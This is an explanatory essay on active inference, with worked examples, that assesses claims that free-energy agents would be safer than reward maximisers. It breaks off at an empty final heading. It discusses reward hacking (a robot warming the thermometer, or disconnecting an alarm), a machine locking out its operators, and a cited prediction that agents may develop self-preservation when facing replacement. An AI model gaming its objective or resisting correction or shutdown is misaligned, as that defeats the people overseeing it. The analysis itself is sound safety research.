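# Free energy minimisation as an objective for artificial agents, and the evidence on its safety

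## What is proposed, and what is claimed for its safety

Active inference is a Bayesian method for building artificial agents, which are programs or robots that sense and act on their surroundings. Each agent uses a probabilistic model of its world to work out what is happening, and it chooses its actions by a closely related calculation, without a reward signal. The method grew out of neuroscience, chiefly the work of Karl Friston at University College London, and some of its advocates now propose it as a safer basis for advanced artificial intelligence than reward.

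In reinforcement learning, as *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) defines it, an agent learns to maximise its expected cumulative reward by interacting with an environment. The designer writes a function that returns a number after each step, and the agent learns whatever behaviour collects the largest total. For example, the designer of a robot that tends a greenhouse might award one point for every hour in which the thermometer reads warm. The robot could then collect every point by learning to hold the thermometer against the heater while the plants freeze.

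The designer of an active inference robot specifies, as a probability, how often the thermometer should read warm, instead of writing a reward function. She also supplies a model of how the heater, the weather and the thermometer affect one another, or lets the robot learn one. The robot looks for plans (sequences of future actions) that would produce the specified readings. It also favours plans that would give it new information, such as walking over to check the heater. The two approaches are closely related mathematically, and under certain assumptions active inference reproduces a form of reward maximisation.

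### The basic terms

A *hidden state* is a fact about the world that the agent cannot sense directly, such as whether the heater works. An *observation* is a sensor reading, here warm or cold. A *generative model* is the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states change and how they produce observations. Suppose the robot's model gives the heater a 0.8 chance of working, and a warm reading a 0.9 chance if the heater works and a 0.2 chance if it is broken. The total probability of a warm reading is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and that of a cold reading is 0.24.

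The *surprisal* of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability under the model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The warm reading has a surprisal of 0.27 nats and the cold one 1.43. An observation that has probability 1 under the model has a surprisal of zero. Surprisal depends on the model used. Friston's example is being out of water, which is very improbable for a fish but ordinary for a cat.

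A *preference prior* is a probability distribution over outcomes that encodes what the designer wants the agent to bring about. It serves the purpose that reward serves in other agents. If the designer wants the greenhouse to be warm nine hours in ten, she assigns 0.9 to warm and 0.1 to cold, and a cold reading then has a surprisal of 2.30 nats under the preference prior. The same reading has a surprisal of 1.43 nats under the robot's forecast. The two values can change independently. Once the robot learns that the heater is broken, it forecasts cold with probability 0.8. The surprisal under the forecast then drops to 0.22 nats, although the greenhouse is no warmer, and the surprisal under the preference prior stays at 2.30.

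The method compares whole distributions using the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a plan makes warm and cold equally likely. The divergence of this forecast from the preference prior is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.37 nats.

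### From a learning algorithm to a design for agents

The mathematics of free energy minimisation predates its use in artificial agents. In 1995 machine-learning researchers published the Helmholtz machine, a network that performs perception and learning but takes no actions. It learns a generative model of the patterns it receives. Training such a model directly would mean raising the probability it assigns to the data, but each pattern could have arisen in exponentially many ways, too many for any computer to add up. The Helmholtz machine therefore raises a lower bound on the log of that probability, which is easy to calculate. Reversing the sign gives an upper bound on surprisal, called the *variational free energy*.

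Friston proposed that action also minimises free energy. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) tested this idea on the mountain car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must first back away from its goal to gather speed for the climb. The agent had no notion of reward, value or utility, but by minimising free energy it reproduced the solutions that reinforcement learning finds. Friston's review *The free-energy principle* (2010) presented free energy as a single account of perception, action and learning, in which an organism can either revise its beliefs to fit its sensations or act until its sensations fit its beliefs. In other work that year, he and his co-workers explained movement in the second way, with the nervous system predicting the sensations of a raised arm and the muscles raising the arm to produce them.

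Over the next few years, this account of brains became a method for designing agents. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, asked whether explaining adaptive behaviour requires reward, and concluded that optimal behaviour corresponds to prior beliefs about the path the world will take. *What is value* (2012) showed how prior beliefs can replace the cost functions of control theory in decision problems where the agent cannot see the true state. By 2016 the method covered planning, perception and habit formation, and *Active inference and learning* (2016) simulated agents foraging in a maze.

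The white paper *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) proposes building artificial intelligence at large on this basis, through networks of such agents that share their beliefs with one another and with people. All twenty authors list the AI laboratory of the company VERSES as an affiliation, so the paper also states a firm's strategy. It describes the preference prior as scoring how likely it is that "this would happen to me". Some preferences are sharp (not being eaten) and others loose (coffee in the morning, though tea will do). The roadmap in the January 2024 revision allows one year for a stage that the authors equate with artificial general intelligence in the popular sense, and eight years for a planetary super-intelligence.

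In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025), Bo Wen of IBM's Watson research centre counted scaling to real environments among the unsolved problems of existing active inference agents. He proposed to get round this problem by writing the agent's beliefs and preferences in natural language with the help of large language models. His paper makes the fullest case that such agents would be safe.

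### A description of everything and a design for something

"Free energy minimisation" can refer to two different things. The *free energy principle* is Friston's claim that any system that persists can be described as minimising the surprisal of its sensory states. *Active inference*, as engineers use the term, is an agent design with a particular generative model, preference prior and rule for choosing plans.

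In the white paper, Friston and colleagues extend the free energy principle "from rocks to rockstars" and add that everything that exists can be described as engaging in inference. On this reading, a rock tracks its environment because the state of its interior indicates that its surroundings are well below the melting point of rock. It has been hard to settle what kind of statement the principle is. In *First principles in the life sciences*, Colombo and Wright (2018) found that other writers had called it a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative.

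Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes on brain-like AI and its safety, wrote in a 2023 post, *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, that the principle is an unfalsifiable tautology. Like any theorem, it follows from its premises, which are roughly that the thing in question maintains itself and holds together, so anything derived from the principle could be derived from those premises without it. That alone is not a flaw, because the same is true of Noether's theorem, which ties the symmetries of physical laws to conserved quantities. But physicists who try to avoid Noether's theorem keep running into it, while Byrnes had not yet found a claim about how the brain works that was easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

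Byrnes's main example is a thermostat. One can say that a thermostat "predicts" a constant room temperature and that the heater makes the prediction come true. Anyone who thinks of the device as a feedback controller can immediately say what happens if the spring sticks, if two thermostats must agree before the heater comes on, or if the heater can start only once an hour. Byrnes bets that people who think of it as a predictor will struggle. He also objects to using the word "prediction" for both the thermostat and a weather-forecasting supercomputer, which actually computes a signal that approximates a later one.

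Beren Millidge, whom Byrnes cites as a proponent who accepts the charge of tautology, had already answered part of it in *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020). He invents a "Principle of Prime Action", according to which every particle moves so that a physical quantity called the action is a prime number. Nobody can refute this principle, since one can always construct a formula that makes the action prime. Yet the real principle of least action is better, because the formulas it requires are simple. An unfalsifiable principle can therefore be useful if it describes the world economically. Byrnes disputes that the free energy principle does this, and *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a later preprint, disputes it more harshly, calling the principle a relabelling of ordinary feedback control.

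Roman Leventov replied to Byrnes within days, in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. He values the principle for its generality. Nobody knows what architecture the first artificial general intelligence will have, he argues, so a vocabulary for goals and agency that fits every architecture is useful. He cites an experiment in which neurons in a dish, wired to a simulated game of Pong, appeared to learn within five minutes under feedback that the experimenters had designed from active inference. He thinks it would be possible, but hard, to make sense of the result without the theory. The experiment concerns how neurons learn and has no bearing on how safe an artificial agent would be.

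More importantly for safety, Leventov gives up the claim that active inference follows from the free energy principle. As he reads the current mathematics, the principle concerns only a system's beliefs about the present. Active inference adds beliefs about the future, which serve as goals, and a rule for selecting actions based on them. He is unconvinced by the passages in which Friston and others move from the principle to active inference, and prefers to call active inference a theory of agency inspired by the principle, with its own assumptions. He also doubts the theory itself, because it assumes that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one coherent probability distribution, and he thinks most cognitive systems cannot. He still expects it to be useful, as Newton's mechanics is.

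On this reading, Byrnes and Leventov disagree about whether the principle is worth having but agree on its logical status. A description that is true of every persisting system cannot by itself distinguish the safe ones. Byrnes suggests testing any claim that the principle implies organisms do X by looking for a simple system that keeps itself intact without doing X. The same test can be applied to the claim that the principle implies accepting shutdown. A machine that guards its power supply and locks out its operators keeps itself intact, arguably better than one with a working off switch, and the principle describes both. The white paper also cites a result that all canonical neural networks minimise their free energy. If so, the networks inside today's reward-trained agents do too, and free energy minimisation in this broad sense cannot be the reason their replacements would be safer.

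This also limits what one can conclude from Wen's remark that active inference offers "stronger theoretical guarantees through its basis in variational principles". The variational mathematics guarantees that free energy never falls below surprisal, but it does not constrain the preference prior, whether the designer specifies it or the agent learns it.

The design, however, can fail, and an engineer can test it by building an active inference agent and a reward maximiser, putting them in the same environment and counting what goes wrong. Some of Byrnes's criticisms apply to the design. He argues that fitting predictions to the world and fitting the world to predictions need different algorithms, because a failed prediction is followed by the right answer, whereas a failed action does not reveal which action would have been better. Leventov answers that a brain or a machine couples the two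 processes, so it makes sense to study the joint system as well as its parts. In December 2024 Byrnes added that people can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it, and that active inference seems at odds with this. This is a strong objection to calling goals predictions, and the white paper is open to it because it makes preferences part of the generative model. The objection is weaker against the equations that Wen sets out, which have separate terms for the forecast under a plan and the preferred distribution, so that the greenhouse robot, for example, can forecast cold and prefer warmth.

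### The claims that need testing

Wen makes nearly all the safety claims, and he acknowledges that his predictions "remain hypothetical". Such claims could have three kinds of support, which are not equally strong. First, a safety property could follow from the objective itself, and it would then hold for every agent of this kind, whatever its preferences. Second, it could come from preferences or safeguards that the designer adds, such as the "immutable safety constraints" that Wen plans to seed his agents with. Such a property is real, but a designer might add the same safeguards to a reward maximiser. Third, it could be measured, though any such result needs a stated comparison.

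**Resistance to reward hacking.** Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend, as the robot with the heated thermometer does. Wen contrasts active inference with reward maximisers, which may hack an imperfect reward function or explore dangerously while pursuing it. Friston and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because their agent tries to satisfy many constraints at once and settles for good enough, while a reinforcement learner is the special case that strongly prefers one outcome, called reward, and is nearly indifferent to everything else. A fair trial would give both agents the same thermometer, knowledge of the greenhouse and flawed statement of the goal, then count how often each one warms the thermometer instead of the plants. If only the active inference agent receives a longer and more careful list of preferences, a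 good result should be credited to that list.

**Caution and corrigibility.** According to Wen, the drive to minimise surprise acts as a "natural" risk aversion and also promotes corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets the people responsible for it correct, modify or shut it down. Risk aversion does not obviously lead to corrigibility, since a correction may itself be a surprise that the agent would try to avoid. Wen predicts that his agents may develop forms of self-preservation, and asks future researchers to watch for survival strategies among obsolete agents that face replacement. He proposes to measure how agents respond to human feedback in the middle of a task, and how far their preferences drift from the original constraints. To do well on both measures, an agent would have to keep its preferences stable except when legitimately corrected. The most informative experiment would test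 whether an agent obeys when it must give up outcomes it prefers, because stopping reveals little about an agent that has nothing to lose by it.

**Readable and predictable behaviour.** Advocates disagree about whether explicit generative models make agents easier to understand. Friston and colleagues hold that they make an agent easier to audit, since people can query its beliefs and examine its inferences afterwards, and that agents and people who share a model can predict each other. They claim only that the approach "may help". Wen considers the tables of numbers in which existing agents store their models opaque in any complex setting, with preferences no easier to read than a neural network's weights, so he uses natural language instead. The claim would gain support if people who could inspect an agent's beliefs and preferences predicted its next actions better than people who had only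 watched it, and if this advantage held in models of realistic size. Wen suggests scoring how human-like the agent's written reasoning looks, but this would not test the claim, because reasoning can look human and still have little to do with what the agent does next.

**Robustness to a changed environment.** Distributional shift occurs when an agent meets conditions unlike those in which it learned. Wen expects active inference agents to cope well with it because they track their own uncertainty and act to resolve observations they did not expect. An experimenter could test this by changing the environment without warning, say by swapping the greenhouse's heater for one with reversed controls, and recording how much damage the agent does before it adapts. The agent would need to be compared with a reward maximiser that has an equally good world model and the same ability to plan. Otherwise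 the experiment would measure the benefit of having a model, which reinforcement learners can have too.

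## Variational free energy: how the agent forms beliefs and reacts

An active inference agent has to work out what is happening before it can plan. Suppose a robot looks after a building with a gas boiler. Its generative model gives a gas leak a probability of 0.1. Its alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if there is a leak and 0.1 if there is none. When the alarm sounds, the robot must revise its belief about whether there is a leak.

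With two hypotheses, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. A leak together with an alarm has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and a false alarm has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total probability of an alarm is therefore 0.17, and Bayes' rule puts the probability of a leak at 0.08/0.17, or 0.47. Statisticians call the belief before the observation the prior and the correct belief after it the posterior. With many unknowns, the total is hard to compute, as it was for the Helmholtz machine. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a small model with 80 unknowns of ten possible values each, for which the total is a sum of 10⁸⁰ terms. Variational free energy lets an agent look for the posterior without computing this sum.

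### Two forms of one quantity

Let s stand for the hidden state (leak or no leak), o for the observation (the alarm), and q(s) for any candidate belief about the state. The variational free energy of that belief is

F = Σ q(s) ln ( q(s) / p(o, s) )

where the sum runs over the states and p(o, s) is the model's joint probability of state and observation, here 0.08 and 0.09. The robot chooses q and already has the model, so it can calculate F for any candidate and adjust the candidate until F stops falling.

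The joint probability p(o, s) equals p(o | s) × p(s). Substituting this splits F into two parts:

F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s) = complexity − accuracy

Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy is the log-probability of the observation in each state, averaged over the belief. If the robot keeps its old belief, complexity is zero and accuracy is 0.1 × ln 0.8 + 0.9 × ln 0.1 = −2.09, so F is 2.09 nats. If it jumps to a belief of 0.9, accuracy rises a lot, but complexity rises even more, so F is higher than before.

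The joint probability also equals p(s | o) × p(o), which gives the second form:

F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ) − ln p(o) = divergence from the posterior + surprisal

| Belief in a leak | Complexity | Minus accuracy | F | Divergence from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 (the old belief) | 0 | 2.09 | 2.09 | 0.32 |
| 0.47 (the posterior) | 0.45 | 1.32 | 1.77 | 0 |
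| 0.90 | 1.76 | 0.43 | 2.19 | 0.42 |

A KL divergence is never negative, so F cannot fall below the surprisal. The surprisal of the alarm is −ln 0.17 = 1.77 nats, whatever the robot believes. When the robot moves from its old belief to the posterior, it removes the divergence of 0.32 nats and lowers F to 1.77 nats. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains that revising beliefs tightens the bound but does not change the surprisal, which an agent can reduce only by acting to change what it senses.

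The name comes from a third way of writing F, as an average "energy" minus an entropy, which resembles a formula in thermodynamics, though no physical energy is involved. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) describes variational free energy as a tool for turning Bayes' rule into an optimisation problem, and notes that many other error measures would have the same minimum. An agent that minimises F exactly therefore ends up with the same beliefs as any other Bayesian. A reward maximiser that used Bayes' rule with the same model and the same alarm would also arrive at 0.47, so this half of active inference gives no safety advantage over it.

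### Lowering the bound in practice

Real agents rarely reach the exact minimum. They search a restricted family of beliefs, and the method depends on the kind of model.

Agents with discrete states usually use *message passing*. The designer draws the model as a network in which each unknown connects only to the unknowns that directly affect it. The agent updates its belief about each unknown in turn, using its current beliefs about the neighbouring unknowns, and repeats this until the beliefs settle. The agents in *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) work this way, revising their beliefs about past, present and future states together. De Vries favours message passing for robots because each update is local, so a robot that runs short of time or power can stop early and use the beliefs it has.

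For continuous quantities, such as the concentration of gas in a room, the common method is *gradient descent*, which changes the belief in small steps in whichever direction lowers F. Buckley and colleagues derive the usual version, in which the belief is a narrow bell curve centred on a best estimate μ. Up to a constant, F then becomes a sum of squared prediction errors:

F = (o − μ)² / 2σₒ + (μ − m)² / 2σₘ

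Here m is the model's expected value, and σₒ and σₘ are the variances of the sensor and of that expectation. If the expected value is 10 parts per million and the sensor reads 50, the estimate settles at 30 when the variances are equal, and at 20 when the sensor's variance is three times as large as the expectation's. The inverse of a variance is its *precision*, and the ratio of the two precisions determines how much a surprising reading changes the robot's belief. This method takes little computation because, as Buckley and colleagues note, it keeps only the most likely cause of the data. It suits a concentration that varies around one value, but a single narrow peak cannot represent the belief that the room contains either almost no gas or a great deal.

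A neural network can also learn to produce the belief directly. In the Helmholtz machine, one set of connections turns an input into a belief about its hidden causes, while another generates simulated inputs from hidden causes. After training, the network produces the belief in a single pass. Training reduces F on the training examples, but it does not guarantee a small divergence on an unfamiliar input.

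With any of these methods, the robot can calculate F but can't tell how good its belief is, because separating the divergence from the surprisal requires the total probability it was trying to avoid computing. A high F may mean that something unusual has happened or that the robot has interpreted an ordinary event badly.

### What factorised beliefs cost

The most common restriction is to *factorise* the belief, also called the mean-field approximation. The agent stores a separate distribution for each unknown and ignores how the unknowns depend on one another. For instance, the action-unaware agents hold a separate belief about the state at each time step under each plan.

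In the gas leak example, minimising F over factorised beliefs makes the robot less confident that there is a leak after it hears the alarm. Suppose the robot tracks whether there is a leak now and whether there will be one in a minute, and its model gives a leak only a 1 in 100 chance of starting or stopping within that minute. After the alarm, the exact posterior puts the probability of a leak at 0.47 at both times, and the two states almost always agree. A factorised belief treats them as independent, so with 0.47 for each it implies a chance of about one half that a leak will start or stop within the minute. The model makes such a change very improbable, so this belief has an F of 3.38 nats. The best factorised belief has an F of only 2.40 nats, and it puts the probability of a leak at about 0.01, a tenth of what it was before the alarm.

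This overconfidence results from the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. F weights each error by the agent's own belief, so it heavily penalises belief in possibilities to which the posterior gives almost no probability, but penalises much less the neglect of possibilities to which the posterior gives substantial probability. F is therefore often lowest when the agent chooses one explanation and drops the other. This example also has a second, slightly worse solution, with the probability of a leak at about 0.99 and an F of 2.51. An agent that improves its beliefs step by step can end up at either solution, depending on where it starts. With the two distributions in the opposite order, the best factorised belief would be 0.47 at both times, but computing it would require averages over the unknown posterior.

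Factorising can also spoil the agent's behaviour. Gottwald and Braun found that agents with factorised beliefs may fail to pursue their goals even when moving around a simple grid. One remedy is the Bethe approximation, which keeps joint beliefs about neighbouring unknowns, such as the leak now and the leak in a minute. It is exact when the network of unknowns has no loops, as is usually the case in active inference models. Overconfidence therefore comes from a particular shortcut, and designers can often avoid it by using more computation. Avoiding it matters for safety because an agent that is already certain has little reason to check its beliefs.

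De Vries defends restricted beliefs by appealing to axioms for consistent reasoning. These axioms single out F as the way to rank beliefs under constraints, and he counts a limit on the form of the belief as one such constraint. Bayes' rule is then the special case in which the data are the only constraint. But the axioms show only that the chosen belief, 0.01 in the example, ranks highest among those allowed.

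He also argues that F is a better guide to choosing a model than the surprisal alone, because a poorer model with easier inference can be more useful in practice. He treats the divergence as the effort needed to solve the problem, but it measures the error in the belief, not computing time or power. Choosing a model by F can go wrong in the gas example. A model without leaks, in which the alarm sounds at random 12 per cent of the time, has an F of 2.12 nats. The model with leaks has an F of 2.40 nats when beliefs are factorised, so a robot that chose the model with the lower F would stop considering leaks. With exact inference, the model with leaks has an F of 1.77 nats, and the robot would keep it.

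### When the right hypothesis is missing

Even exact inference only compares the hypotheses in the model. Suppose there is no leak, but the alarm has jammed and sounds at each of twenty checks. The model has no state for a jammed alarm and treats the checks as independent evidence, so the posterior probability of a leak is almost exactly 1, and F is 6.77 nats. The correct belief, that there is no leak, would have an F of about 46 nats, so the wrong belief scores much better.

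The robot would not notice the error by watching for an unusually high F either. During a real leak, the alarm would be silent at about one check in five, and the model predicts an average surprisal of about 12.3 nats over twenty checks. The jammed alarm produces less surprisal than this because a constant signal is easy to predict. If the designer adds a jammed alarm to the model with a prior probability of only 0.01, F falls to 4.50 and the jam becomes the most probable explanation, with a probability of 0.90.

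The same limit appears in an example that de Vries uses to teach model selection, in which a coin lands heads four times in seven tosses. Both candidate models favour tails, one strongly and the other more weakly. The second gives the sequence a probability of 0.0048, about ten times the first model's 0.00046, so it is selected, and it predicts heads on the next toss with probability 0.43. A fair-coin model would have given the sequence a higher probability than either, 0.0078, but it was not among the candidates. Learning does not automatically solve this problem. The action-unaware agents start with a poor model of their maze and improve it by adjusting its probabilities, but only within a list of states and observations that the designer has supplied.

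### Acting to fulfil predictions

An agent can also lower F by acting until its sensations match its predictions, as in Friston's account of the raised arm. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (2021) traces this idea to the ideomotor principle, which William James discussed in 1890 and according to which imagining the effects of a voluntary movement produces the movement. Buckley and colleagues describe an organism whose model includes a desired temperature. When the sensed temperature differs from the predicted one, the organism moves in whichever direction reduces the error, much as a thermostat corrects deviations from its set point. To do this, the organism needs to know how its actions affect its sensors.

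Perception therefore reduces F by changing the belief, and action reduces the same F by changing the observation. An action that reduces F is not necessarily a good one. In the gas model, silence has a probability of 0.83 and a surprisal of only 0.19 nats. The robot can silence the alarm by repairing the leak or by disconnecting the alarm, and F is the same for both in this simple model.

Another problem with using one F for both purposes is that the prediction that drives the action also biases the belief. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues measured this bias in robot arms in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (2022). The standard active inference controller writes the target position into the prior over the arm's current position. Its estimate therefore settles between the sensor reading and the target, and the remaining error drives the motor. In one simulated trial, an obstacle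 held a joint at −0.355 radians while its target was −0.2. The controller estimated the joint's position as −0.304, about a third of the way from its actual position to the target.

The blocked arm also pushed harder and harder, because the controller adds up its prediction error over time. When the obstacle disappeared, the arm overshot its target. In 100 simulated tasks with random collisions, the standard controller overshot by an average of 43.9 per cent, against 11.65 per cent for a redesigned controller. Its average error in the estimated position was 0.1695 radians, against 0.0005 for the redesigned one. Without collisions, the standard controller overshot less, by 0.12 per cent against 8.44 per cent. It also overshot badly on a real seven-jointed arm that a person pushed, pulled and held. Such overshoot could injure someone nearby.

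Baioumy and colleagues attribute these faults to the controller's design, not to active inference itself. Their redesigned version also minimises free energy, but it puts the target in a separate distribution over actions, so the target no longer distorts the estimate of the arm's position. They also note that, under certain assumptions, the standard controller is equivalent to a proportional-integral controller, a common industrial device that responds to both the current and the accumulated error. Control engineers have long known that such devices build up excessive force when something blocks them. This supports Byrnes's point about the thermostat, because the failure is easier to foresee when the system is described in terms of feedback control than in terms of prediction.

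The bias would matter more in an agent that monitors hazards. If a designer expressed a preference for a safe building by lowering the prior probability of a leak from 0.1 to 0.01, the alarm would raise the robot's belief in a leak to only 0.07 instead of 0.47. The bias can also mislead a robot about its own sensors. Baioumy and his co-authors noted in *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* (2020) that when such a controller learns how noisy its sensors are, its estimate no longer reflects their actual noise, and the robot may judge a working sensor to be faulty.

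### Why free energy cannot choose between plans

This kind of reaction needs only the current error. After the alarm, however, the robot might close the main valve, inspect the boiler or call an engineer, and F cannot rank these plans. F is calculated from an observation, and the only one the robot has is the alarm. With the same belief about the present, F is 1.77 nats whichever plan the robot intends to follow.

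F can help an agent recognise which plan it has been following. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* describes agents that have no record of their past actions and must infer them from their observations. In a T-shaped maze with up to 64 possible action sequences, F rose for sequences that did not fit the observations so far. These agents learned the maze almost as quickly as agents that knew their past actions. With occasional lapses, all ten reached the goal from about the 36th attempt, compared with the 33rd for the others. But the observation terms in F only cover steps up to the present, so two plans that share a past and differ only in the future fit the evidence equally well.

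To compare such plans, an agent must use its model to predict the outcome of each. Most active inference agents then score the plans with a second function, expected free energy, which averages over the observations a plan might produce. Gottwald and Braun argue that this weakens the claim that the agents have a single objective, because they minimise one free energy in perception and a different one in action. This separation is a design choice and does not follow from the mathematics of variational inference.

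## Expected free energy: how the agent chooses plans

The *expected free energy* of a plan, written G, is a score that the agent calculates from its own forecast of where the plan would lead. The score is lower, and therefore better, the more closely the predicted outcomes match the preferred ones and the more the agent would learn on the way.

### Two readings of one score

Let π stand for a plan, q(s | π) for the agent's forecast of the hidden state under that plan, and q(o | π) for its forecast of the observation. Let c(o) be the preference prior. One common definition is

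G(π) = KL( q(o | π) ‖ c(o) ) + Σ q(s | π) H[p(o | s)] = risk + ambiguity

*Risk* is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. H is entropy, the average surprisal of a distribution. It is zero when the outcome is certain and 0.69 nats for a fair coin. *Ambiguity* is therefore the noise that would remain in the observations even if the agent knew the hidden state.

The second reading comes from regrouping the same terms. The risk equals minus the entropy of the predicted observations, minus their expected log-probability under the preference prior. Moving the entropy next to the ambiguity gives

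G(π) = − Σ q(o | π) ln c(o) − ( H[q(o | π)] − Σ q(s | π) H[p(o | s)] )

= minus expected log-preference − information gain

The bracket is how much knowing the state would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the observation. By Bayes' rule, it also equals the average KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about the state after and before the observation, which is why it counts as *information gain*. An agent that lowers G therefore looks for both preferred outcomes and observations that will change its beliefs about the state.

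Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, derive one form from the other. The derivation requires that the plan affect the observation only through the state and that the forecast obey Bayes' rule. In practice, the agent must also expect to interpret its future observations correctly. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, state this as an assumption that the agent's approximate inference has succeeded. The factorised beliefs that nearly led the robot to dismiss the gas leak would violate this assumption.

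The robot with the gas boiler can now compare two plans, using its gas detector at the boiler or using it in the corridor. After the alarm, it puts the probability of a leak at 0.47. The detector reads "gas" or "clear". At the boiler it is right 95 per cent of the time, but the robot has to switch off the heating to get there, which makes the building cool. In the corridor the building stays warm, but the detector is too far from the boiler and gives either reading at random. The designer assigns a preference of 0.6 to a warm building and 0.4 to a cool one, and has no preference between the two readings.

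| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Minus expected log-preference | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the boiler | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| Stay in the corridor | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

Both readings give the same G. Inspecting lowers expected log-preference by 0.41 nats, because the building gets cold, but yields 0.49 nats of information, so the robot inspects. It would inspect as long as the loss stayed below 0.49 nats, which means a preference for warmth below about 0.62. If the designer had assigned 0.9 to warm, the loss would have been 2.20 nats and the robot would have stayed where it was, despite an even chance of a gas leak down the hall.

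The designer who chose that number was probably thinking about comfort, but the number also determines how much comfort the robot will give up for information, because G measures both in nats and adds them with equal weight. The information gain doesn't depend on what is at stake. A test that was 95 per cent reliable would yield the same 0.49 nats if the question were whether the boiler has a blue casing, provided the robot was equally unsure about it. The information gain from a yes-or-no question about the hidden state can never exceed 0.69 nats.

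Some versions of G include another term, called *novelty*, for information about the model itself. If the robot does not know how reliable its detector is, for instance, this term favours plans that would let it find out.

### From scores to actions

A basic planner goes through the following steps.

1. **List the plans.** The agent writes down every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps ahead, called the horizon.
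2. **Predict the states.** It starts from its present belief and uses its model to work out how each action would change the hidden state.
3. **Predict the observations.** For each predicted state, the sensor model gives the probability of each reading.
4. **Score each plan.** The agent calculates G at every future step and adds up the results.
5. **Turn the scores into probabilities.** Each plan receives a probability proportional to exp(−G). In the example, the robot would inspect with probability 0.52. Programmers often multiply G by a constant first to make the choice more decisive. With a constant of 16, the probability of inspecting rises to 0.80.
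6. **Act.** The agent adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with the same action, and performs one first action. As de Vries notes, it may take the most probable action or draw one at random, depending on how the designer has specified the actuator.
7. **Update and repeat.** The new observation changes the belief. If the detector at the boiler reads "gas", the probability of a leak rises to 0.94. If it reads "clear", it falls to 0.04. The agent then plans again from the new belief.

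Adding up separate scores in step 4 is an approximation, because it treats the agent's beliefs about different times as independent. The same kind of factorisation caused overconfidence in perception. Step 5 gives plans with nearly equal scores nearly equal probabilities, so a robot that draws its actions at random will often take the second-best plan, which makes it harder to predict.

### The cost of listing plans

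The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent plans ahead. A robot with four possible actions at each step has 256 plans for four steps and about a trillion for twenty. An agent therefore cannot score every plan for a task of realistic length.

Champion and colleagues point to Monte Carlo tree search as one remedy. The planner treats the possible futures as a tree in which each branch is an action. It extends the tree a little at a time, mostly along branches where G has been low so far but sometimes along branches it has rarely tried. This makes long horizons feasible, but the planner may never consider the plan that would have scored best.

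A fixed sequence also commits the agent to its later actions before it knows what it will observe along the way, and more computing power would not fix this. Suppose that after the inspection the robot can close the gas valve or leave it open, and that the building's manager then reports either "normal" or "fault". She reports a fault if gas is escaping through an open valve or if the robot has closed the valve for no reason. The designer assigns 0.9 to "normal".

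Two fixed plans begin with an inspection. If the robot inspects and then closes the valve whatever it finds, the outcome is normal with probability 0.47, and the expected negative log-preference is 1.27 nats. If it inspects and then leaves the valve open, the figure is 1.14 nats. The sensible course is to inspect and close the valve only if the detector reads "gas". This gives a normal outcome 95 per cent of the time and lowers the figure to 0.22 nats, but it is not on the list of plans because it is not a fixed sequence. A planner that scores only fixed sequences therefore leaves out the practical use of the inspection and counts only its information gain.

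*Sophisticated inference*, which Friston and co-workers introduced in 2021, lets the agent consider such conditional plans. At each imagined step, the planner branches on its possible actions and the observations that might follow. It works out what it would believe after each observation and chooses the next action separately on each branch. It then works backwards from the last step, using the value of the best later responses to evaluate the first action. The agent's preferences therefore affect how much a piece of information matters. Finding out about a leak matters more than finding out the colour of the casing because the robot would act differently if it knew about the leak. A reward maximiser that planned this way would gain the same benefit.

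Branching on observations makes the tree grow faster. With four actions and two possible observations, four steps produce 4,096 branches instead of 256. Sophisticated inference improves what the planner evaluates, but it saves computation only if the planner also cuts off or merges branches.

Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, tested how much this matters in a small artificial environment, the Reactivity Maze. The agent has to finish on one of two positions in a ring of five, but does not know which. Visiting a cue reveals the right one and then moves the agent to a random point on the ring, so the correct next move depends on where it lands. The agent can instead take a safe exit that gives a third of the full reward. Sophisticated inference reached the correct goal in 95 of 100 episodes. A standard planner that scored fixed sequences by G went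 to the cue in 55 episodes and reached the goal in 12.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) reports a much smaller gap in a closely related experiment. Sophisticated inference succeeded in 94 per cent of 200 episodes and the standard planner in 61 per cent. Sophisticated inference did better in both experiments, but the size of its advantage seems sensitive to details, because the environments differed only slightly, in the built-in penalty for visiting the cue.

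In the most telling result of *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, an agent kept the information-seeking terms but could not make its future actions depend on future states. It visited the cue in every episode but reached the goal in only 1% of them, so seeking information is not enough to make an agent use what it learns.

### Where the score comes from

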